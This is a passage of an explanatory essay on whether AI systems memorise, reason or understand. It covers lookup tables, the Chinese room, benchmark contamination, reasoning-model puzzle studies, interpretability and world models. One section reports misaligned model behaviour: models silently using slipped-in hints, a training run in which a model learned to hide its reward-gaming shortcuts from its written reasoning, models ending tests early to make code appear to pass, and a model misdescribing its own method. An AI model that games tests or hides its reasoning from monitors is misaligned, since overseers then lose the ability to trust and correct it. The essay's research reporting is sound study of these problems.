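Shieber then calculates how long a conversation has to be before no table could cover it. He generously assumes that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which means the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each character. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more plausible texts than bits in the universe. People speak that many words in less than a minute. Even if his estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the test would need only about 800 words.

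Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortens the limit further by taking the speed of light into account. A machine the size of the universe would be useless, because a reply stored on its far side could not arrive in time. He calculates that a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for about 27 seconds at most. One with a radius of a mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds. Extra size helps so little because each additional second of speech multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

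The proof depends on judges choosing from everything they might say, but real judges favour a few familiar topics. It also addresses only Block's objection. Shieber says that passing the test might still be insufficient for intelligence for some other reason.

### Is compression a mark of intelligence?

A machine that passes the Turing test without a complete table of replies must produce them from something vastly smaller. Some people think this compactness is itself a sign of intelligence. Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sets out the argument that, to explain how a compact program could hold such conversations, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. According to McDermott, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed requiring compression as well as success on the test. Mahoney (1999), in *Text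 Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, suggested measuring progress in AI by how much a program can compress a standard collection of text. Compression and prediction are closely related, because a program that predicts a text well needs to record only the places where the text departs from its predictions.

Aaronson finds this reply interesting but won't endorse it. The reply implies that a difference in size might mean one system has a mind and another doesn't, even if their outputs are exactly the same.

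Compression alone is not enough for intelligence, as the calculator shows. A complete table of the sums of any two numbers of up to eight digits would need about 10¹⁶ entries. The calculator replaces this table with a small circuit that adds and carries. This is a huge compression, but it captures a single regular pattern that engineers already understood. Conversation has no such simple pattern, so compressing it is a much greater achievement and better evidence of intelligence.

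A process could be compact and still be the wrong kind to count as intelligent. Block imagines a robot that looks like you and contains a computer that uses a complete description of your psychology to work out what you would say, then makes the robot say it. The robot doesn't need an enormous lookup table, but Block doubts that deducing your thoughts amounts to thinking them. This is less convincing than his toaster verdict, since a system that reproduces every step of someone's reasoning seems to be doing more than retrieving replies. Block later admitted to Shieber that he had gone too far. In the Daily Nous discussion, Maudlin argues more generally that if an unintelligent system can give the right outputs in principle, its size doesn't matter.

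McDermott disputes the verdict that the look-up machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. If an intelligent program could simulate Aunt Bertha, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table of all its replies, without a team of writers. Programmers often convert programs into faster equivalents, and McDermott sees no reason why this conversion should remove the intelligence. One could answer that the thinking took place while the procedure filled the table, and that looking up a reply afterwards is like playing a recording. But his argument does show that the verdict depends on more than the simplicity of the look-up step, because every computer consists of simple steps at a low enough level.

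### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980) made a different argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He chooses which symbols to send back by following rules that identify them only by their shapes, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says he would still not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols according to their form, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

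People often confuse Searle's argument with Block's because in both, something that seems to understand nothing converses well. Block's machine isn't intelligent because it only retrieves answers. Searle's rules can be as compact and sophisticated as anyone likes, and may include rules for drawing inferences or learning from earlier questions. He objects that none of this gives the symbols a meaning for whoever manipulates them, so Shieber's limits on storage don't affect his argument. Block thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

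The best-known response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system of person, rules and notes may understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if Searle does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. But parts of a person can do things that the person cannot. The immune system, for instance, can distinguish between two viruses that the person has never heard of. If Searle had memorised rules rich enough to sustain any conversation in Chinese, two sets of abilities might exist in one head, and asking him in English would reveal only one of them. Searle's own ignorance of Chinese therefore cannot settle whether the other set would include understanding.

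Searle also points out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so a program that simulates understanding need not understand anything. But a program that simulates a calculator produces real sums. The dispute is partly about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and the thought experiment relies on an undefended intuition about this.

### Test questions in the training data

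Real AI tests are much easier to pass with stored answers than Block's is. A program can pass a benchmark of a thousand fixed questions by storing only a thousand answers. Shieber describes a similar problem with the "cooked demo", in which someone asks a program only about topics it was prepared for. The demo may impress observers, but it provides no evidence of a general ability.

Language models can have this advantage without anyone intending it. People publish benchmarks and discuss them online, and developers train models on text from the internet. The training data can therefore include test questions or answers, which researchers call contamination.

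In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models scored well on GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, partly because they had trained on its problems. They commissioned about a thousand new word problems that no model could have trained on. These resembled the old ones in the number of steps they required and in how often people solved them. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

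Many of the leading models showed little or no drop in score, and every model could solve some of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it could not explain most of the correct answers. New problems of a familiar type are a limited check, however, because a model may have learned a routine for that type. Some models that solve a well-known puzzle fail when testers alter it.

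### Cues that give the answer away

A test-taker can also find the right answer to a new question for the wrong reason. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. Hans had been responding to small, unintended movements that people made when he reached the right number.

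Written tests can contain such cues too. If the author of a multiple-choice question takes more care over the correct option than over the others, a test-taker may be able to identify it from its style alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction?* (2024), Nishant Balepur, Abhilasha Ravichander and Rachel Rudinger gave four language models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, in one case by 33 percentage points.

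Balepur and colleagues found no evidence that memorisation alone explained how models chose correct answers without seeing the question. The models seemed to use relationships among the options, and could sometimes infer the missing question. Reconstructing a question from its possible answers takes some skill, and a person who did it might seem clever. But a high score may then be evidence of that skill rather than the one the benchmark is supposed to measure.

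Testers can check for such cues by showing only the answer options without the question, and for memorised answers by writing new questions. An open problem in mathematics rules out both more thoroughly. When Claude found its counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture, it had no options to choose from and there was no existing answer to memorise.

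## Whether a system that produces reasoning is reasoning

A machine with no stored answer must find one some other way, and current language models appear to do so visibly. A reasoning model may write pages of working before it answers a hard problem. Whether this working is reasoning depends partly on what "reasoning" means.

Suppose three pupils hand in the same correct working for 25 + 47, with a 1 carried to the tens column and 72 as the answer. Anna used a hidden calculator and invented the working afterwards to satisfy the teacher. Ben and Carla got the answer by carrying. Carla can also add the same digits in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten and the answer is 73, but Ben is lost there. The pupils differ on three standards:

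- **Validity:** the steps are correct. All three pupils meet this standard.
- **Dependence:** the answer came from the steps. Ben and Carla meet this standard, and Anna does not.
- **Transfer:** the method carries over to unfamiliar cases. Only Carla meets this standard.

### How a reasoning model works

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, because the text so far passes through a fixed number of layers. Some problems need more successive steps than the layers can perform. Writing the steps down gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next.

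Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much writing out steps helps. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. The task takes no planning. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could do more than 100.

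Asking an ordinary model to think step by step improves its answers, and reinforcement learning improves them further. The model typically makes many attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Over many problems, the model learns to write whatever tends to lead to correct answers, which can include checking a result or abandoning an approach. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* also lists theorem-proving data and a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems among the training materials.

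The model also learns how long to keep writing, and it usually writes more on harder problems. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours steps that help without requiring the model to report how it reached the answer. A model could therefore produce valid steps that played no part in its answer, as Anna did.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple examined whether the extra working reflects a general ability to solve problems. They first compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on mathematics benchmarks. On an older benchmark, ordinary models did about as well when they could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. The reasoning models had a clearer advantage on newer competition problems. This could be because the newer problems needed more reasoning, or because fewer of them were in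 the training data.

The researchers therefore turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

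The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

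### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had counted practical limits as failures of reasoning. At about ten tokens a move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens cannot write out the solution for 13 disks. Some models had stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, but models had received zero for not solving it. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

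Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, and in a revised version Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. But the token limit cannot explain the main result. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and they made illegal moves long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. In the river puzzle, the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a case that takes 11 moves.

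Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed the need for a long answer by letting a model play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time and see the new position after each move. Its performance collapsed just as early.

Shojaee and colleagues compare Lawsen's program to the use of software in an integration exam, where the teacher wants to know what the student understands. They also point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. However, writing out 1,023 moves is a poor test of understanding too, because a person who understood the puzzle might well make a mistake, while a ten-line program with no understanding would make every move correctly.

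### Small errors in long tasks

If each move has the same independent probability *p* of being right, and the model never corrects a mistake, the probability of completing *L* moves is *p*ᴸ. A sudden collapse as *L* grows therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped reasoning.

| Chance that each move is right | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
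| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sharp drops in accuracy. They took the drops as a sign of pattern matching because they assumed that a system that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually. The effect of small errors over many moves undermines this argument. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but almost never with ten. The researchers themselves give the formula *p*ᴸ, the chance of getting *L* steps right when each is right with probability *p*, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

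Real errors are not independent, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a formula of this kind fits the data poorly. They suggest that small inaccuracies build up in the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets, until the total is large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula depends on the length of the task, *c*, a noise rate, *r*, and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, *q*. With *q* = 2 it reduces to:

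accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

If *r* is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. The general formula mostly fitted well across about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks and three models, though it failed completely in one case. Raju and Netrapalli offer the formula as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses.

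Sinha and colleagues also blame execution rather than planning. This would explain why the algorithm didn't help in Apple's experiment, since the models already followed the right plan at the start. It also fits what happened when engineers made execution more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The engineers supplied the strategy, split the task into single moves and chose each move by majority among the answers from repeated calls to a model. The achievement therefore belongs to the whole system, and it shows reliable execution more than reasoning.

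Execution errors do not explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, then at the same error rate per move it would make 40 correct moves about 94 per cent of the time. Yet with eight disks, models typically failed around move 40. Length explains even less about the river puzzle, where the same model went wrong after about four moves, although it made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the model had probably seen few of them. If so, the model failed to transfer its ability to a less familiar puzzle.

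Later models do better at execution. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add more than 2,100 numbers in their task. But *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it still failed on many harder logic puzzles. The paper covers ten kinds of puzzle, with five of each kind at each level of difficulty. GPT-5 solved all 50 at the lowest level, 38 and 33 at the next two, and only 4 of the 50 hardest. Those 4 were all Sudoku, by far the best known of the ten kinds. On six of the ten, GPT-5 also wrote less at the hardest level than at the level below, much as Apple's researchers had found with earlier models.

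### Right answers by the wrong rule

Longer puzzles test endurance as well as reasoning, so another approach is to keep the problem short and change something that should not matter. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis is irrelevant, so the total is 190, yet some models subtracted five. Apple's researchers found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details. A model that subtracts the small kiwis seems to be following a pattern from other word problems, in which numbers usually matter, instead of working out what the question means.

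In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues also looked for wrong rules behind right answers, using puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver infers a rule, such as "remove the smallest object", from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid, then judged whether the stated rule was the one the puzzle's author intended. When the grids came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, yet the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. A score based only on the finished grids would therefore overestimate the models' grasp of the rules with text and underestimate it with images.

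One weakness of this method is that the rule a model outputs may not be the one it used. A more direct test is a new grid for which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. Mitchell has argued for controlled experiments of this kind, and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she recommends borrowing methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

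Models can also state a rule correctly but fail to use it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but often made mistakes when recognising examples or producing their own. GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then completed such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

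People who can define a concept can usually apply it, which is why teachers ask for definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues showed that a correct definition is not a safe basis for inferring the same ability in the models they tested, nearly all of which lacked reasoning training. Their study is weaker evidence about models that can check a draft before answering.

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, try to account for the successes and failures of language models. If a prompt reads "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model will answer 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model must have picked up the unstated rule of adding one. But they also cite a test in which GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of block-stacking problems, and almost none once researchers replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones, even though the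 structure of the problems was the same. They conclude that models extrapolate from their training data, with the prompt directing them to the relevant parts, but cannot apply what they know to truly new cases.

The first half of this view is plausible, but the second half is outdated because it rests on models from 2024 and earlier. By December 2026, AI systems had settled open problems in mathematics, which requires applying known methods to a new case. Calling this extrapolation would mean that much of what mathematicians do is extrapolation too.

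### When the written steps hide the real ones

Anna's working was valid but did not produce her answer, and researchers have found the same in language models. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions, and some models changed their answers to match. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned the hint in about one in four of these cases. In the others, the written steps left out something that had influenced the answer.

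Training can widen this gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model left 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

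The comparison run suggests that the pressure on the written reasoning caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as one reason Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. It was only one small run, but it shows that a model's written reasoning can become less informative without its behaviour improving.

Written reasoning still carries a good deal of information. Naru News describes OpenAI research in which an automated monitor looked for cases where a model ended tests early to make its code appear to pass. The monitor detected 60 per cent of cases when it had access only to the model's actions, and 95 per cent when it also had access to the reasoning. When a model cannot do a task without written steps, as with Sinha and colleagues' long sums, the steps must be contributing something. Hints are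 different because they let the model reach an answer without the working.

### Steps inside the model

Some sceptics think a language model's written steps only imitate reasoning, even when they improve its answers. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, consider inference to an explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. They argue that a language model gives such explanations because its training text contains many like them. On their view, it produces likely continuations of a text but has no rules of logic, does not test hypotheses and cannot check its explanations against the world. They say that when a prompt to think step by step improves its answers, the model is copying the way people set out correct solutions.

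This is partly a claim about what happens inside the model, which researchers can investigate directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin" without writing any steps. The researchers found an internal pattern that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the pattern for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, rather than relying only on a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

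This is evidence against the view that a model goes straight from one set of familiar words to another. It does not show that all of a model's answers involve intermediate steps, because the researchers could trace only some answers and found some direct associations even in the Dallas example.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model misreported its method. When it added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as in school arithmetic. In another case, the researchers gave it a calculation it could not do internally, along with a suggested answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote down an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

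People misreport their reasoning as well. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it swinging, and most then solved the problem within a minute. When he asked how they had thought of the solution, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. One, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging through trees.

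An inaccurate report therefore does not rule out reasoning. Maier's subjects worked out how to join the cords, although they were wrong about what gave them the idea. But if we do not rely on people's accounts to find out how they solved a problem, we should not rely on a model's account either.

### Which standards current systems meet

The leading systems clearly meet the standard of validity in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step. It is harder to tell whether they meet it outside such fields, because a fluent argument can contain errors that nobody notices.

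Whether an answer depends on the reasoning steps varies from case to case. To establish that it does, researchers need to change or remove a step and see whether the answer changes as it should. Models passed this test in the Dallas example, but their unacknowledged use of hints shows that they do not always pass it. There is less doubt when the model is asked for a proof, because the steps are the answer. The model may have found the steps in a different order from the one it wrote, but a mathematician's published proof also leaves out the false starts.

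Transfer is the most demanding standard, and the evidence for it is mixed. The mathematical results of 2026 meet it in one field, because nobody had shown the systems how to solve those problems. The puzzle experiments are evidence against transfer, but they mostly involved models from 2025 or earlier, and some of the failures came from the length of the task. A convincing test would use short problems with unfamiliar rules and check that small changes to the wording do not affect the result.

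A calculator meets the standard of dependence because its answer comes from the carrying its circuits perform. But an ordinary calculator cannot adapt that procedure to base nine, however many sums it has done. Transfer therefore distinguishes a theorem-proving system from a calculator better than the other two standards do.

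## Whether modelling a nonlinear system takes intelligence

The problem of transfer also arises when machines learn to predict how things change. People think hard to work out where a planet will be next month or whether it will rain on Friday, and machines now make many of these predictions by fitting a model to past data. Many of the systems they model are nonlinear, which means that effects are not proportional to their causes. For example, doubling the dose of a drug may do far more than twice the harm.

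The logistic map is a simple nonlinear rule that biologists use for a population with limited food:

x′ = r·x·(1 − x)

Here *x* is this year's population as a fraction of the largest population the habitat can hold, *x*′ is next year's, and *r* reflects how fast the animals breed. If *r* is 3.9 and *x* is 0.2, next year's population is 3.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.624. Doubling *x* to 0.4 gives 0.936, which is less than twice 0.624, because the animals are running short of food.

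### How a neural network fits a curve

Suppose a network receives only pairs of numbers produced with *r* = 3.9, such as 0.2 and 0.624, and nobody tells it the rule. A network with one hidden layer of *k* units computes:

g(x) = c₁·σ(a₁x + b₁) + … + cₖ·σ(aₖx + bₖ)

The *a*s, *b*s and *c*s are adjustable parameters, and the function σ is fixed. One common choice of σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so each unit puts one bend in a straight line. The error is the average of (g(x) − x′)² over the examples. The training algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the bent line usually lies close to the data.

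More bends allow a closer fit. Ten straight pieces can follow this curve to within 0.01 everywhere, and a hundred to within 0.0001. The universal approximation theorem extends this to all continuous functions. George Cybenko and others proved early forms of it in 1989, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a precise version in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within that margin of the function throughout the region.

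Landgrebe and Smith, critics of claims about machine intelligence, point out three limits of the theorem. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. It also guarantees nothing outside the region. If the data stop at *x* = 0.5, a network that extends its last straight piece will predict about 1.09 at *x* = 0.8, which is more than the habitat can hold. The true value is 0.624. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed function, but the function changes if *r* does.

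We also learn little about intelligence from the theorem. A table of values at closely spaced points, joined by straight lines, can also approximate any continuous function on such a region. A network may need far fewer stored numbers than a table, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Interpolation, rules and "what if"

If the animals breed more slowly and *r* falls to 3.5, a population of 0.2 becomes 0.56 the next year. A model that learned only the old curve still predicts 0.624, because *r* was never one of its inputs. It can interpolate, meaning it can predict accurately between the examples it was trained on, but only while conditions stay the same.

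A model that recovers the rule can do more, but it cannot recover the whole rule from data for a single value of *r*. The formulas r·x·(1 − x) and r·x − 3.9·x² give the same results when *r* is 3.9, so no learner, however intelligent, could determine from those results alone which formula produced them.

| Model | Prediction for x = 0.2, r = 3.9 | Prediction for x = 0.2, r = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted at r = 3.9 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
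| Wrong rule, r·x − 3.9·x² | 0.624 | 0.544 |
| True rule, r·x·(1 − x) | 0.624 | 0.56 |

A learner needs either data from other values of *r* or background knowledge about what *r* does to predict what would happen if breeding slowed. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about world models, internal structures that let a system predict what would happen, including under changed conditions. Such a model can take an action as input and predict the next state, but if it has trained only on passive observations, it may still mistake a coincidental pattern for a cause. It also needs data on what happens when someone intervenes.

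A correct answer to a "what if" question does not prove that a system has found the rule. A network that took *r* as a second input and trained on many values of *r* between 3 and 4 could get close to 0.56 by interpolation. A one-line program containing the rule could answer every such question about the map, but would be no more intelligent than a calculator.

### Why few people call a weather model intelligent

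Regression means fitting a formula to data to predict a quantity, such as a house's price from its floor area. In *What is Intelligence?*, an article for the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, Fyshe (2025) uses regression to test what an AI would need at a minimum to count as intelligent. Memory is not enough, since Wikipedia has plenty, so Fyshe adds learning and the ability to generalise to new examples. A regression model has these too, and it even has a goal if reducing error counts as one. Fyshe still thinks it would be wrong to call the model intelligent, because it can do only one task. She therefore adds a fourth requirement, the ability to adapt to new tasks, and regards all four as necessary but not sufficient.

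A weather model is a harder case, because it does something no person could do unaided. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS does better than the centre's physics-based model on most variables, with errors 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range.

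Lang and Magnusson explain how such models work in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. In training, the model learns to predict each recorded state of the atmosphere from the one before. To make a forecast, it predicts the next state, then repeats the process from that prediction. ECMWF trained one version mainly on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2022. Early models of this type tended to blur small-scale features. Training to reduce squared error encourages this blurring. If a storm might be in either of two places, predicting a faint storm across both gives the lowest expected error.

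Hardly anyone calls a physics-based weather model intelligent, even though it applies general laws to conditions that have never occurred before. So the fact that an AI weather model has only fitted a curve to past weather is probably not the only reason to deny that it is intelligent. There is some evidence that curve-fitting is a weakness in AI weather models. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, describes a study from May 2026 in which ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat three AI models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. AIFS was not one of the three, but one would expect this result from systems that interpolate.

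Fyshe's explanation applies to both models, since both can only forecast. The AI model learned from data but has no explicit laws, while the physics-based model uses laws that people wrote for it. A system that discovered a law from data would be a better candidate for intelligence than either.

### Orbits without gravity

Astronomy has an example of the difference between predicting and finding a law. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies and *r* is now the distance between them. His law applied to much more than orbits.

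In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to finding the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They trained one with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

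The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had already been using masses and distances to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they looked for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of the five did not involve distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

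Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on a collection of rules of thumb. They also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably covered Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the missing values were poor, so the models often failed to recognise where the law applied, though they may still have learned it.

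In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the transformer's failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network therefore began training with no information about which intervals were close together, which it needed to calculate distances, and it learned this only partly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. It then predicted orbits well, but it did so like Kepler, by representing the shape of the ellipse.

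To get the network to represent Newton's forces, Liu and colleagues had to let it see less of the past. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's motion approximately follows this formula:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only the last two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given 100 positions can continue the ellipse instead. The researchers could read the force from the internal activity of the two-position network with an R² of about 0.999. For the 100-position network, the R² fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

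The network given 100 positions also made more accurate long-range forecasts, so better predictions do not always mean that a system has found the underlying law. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. The experiment also depended heavily on what the researchers already knew. They chose two positions because Newton's theory requires two, and they knew to look for forces inside the network. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so the network could not learn from the data how a heavier sun would change an orbit, just as data from one value of *r* could not show how the system would behave at another.

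### A board inside the network

Experiments with the board game Othello gave more encouraging results. Players take turns placing discs on a board and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the network learned to predict legal moves without ever receiving the rules or seeing a board. It still predicted legal moves when researchers left large parts of the tree of possible games out of its training data, so it was not just recalling games.

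Li and colleagues also found that Othello-GPT's internal activity represented the state of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your current game, in which case whoever laid them out must have been keeping track of the board. Drawing on several earlier studies, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

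Vafa and colleagues are more sceptical. When they trained networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong, but the boards they produced still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks seemed to have learned as much about the board as they needed for the next move. But the same study found that this incomplete knowledge still seemed to help with a new task. The researchers trained two transformers to say which colour had more discs. The one that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, while the one with no earlier training was right 75.4 per cent of the time.

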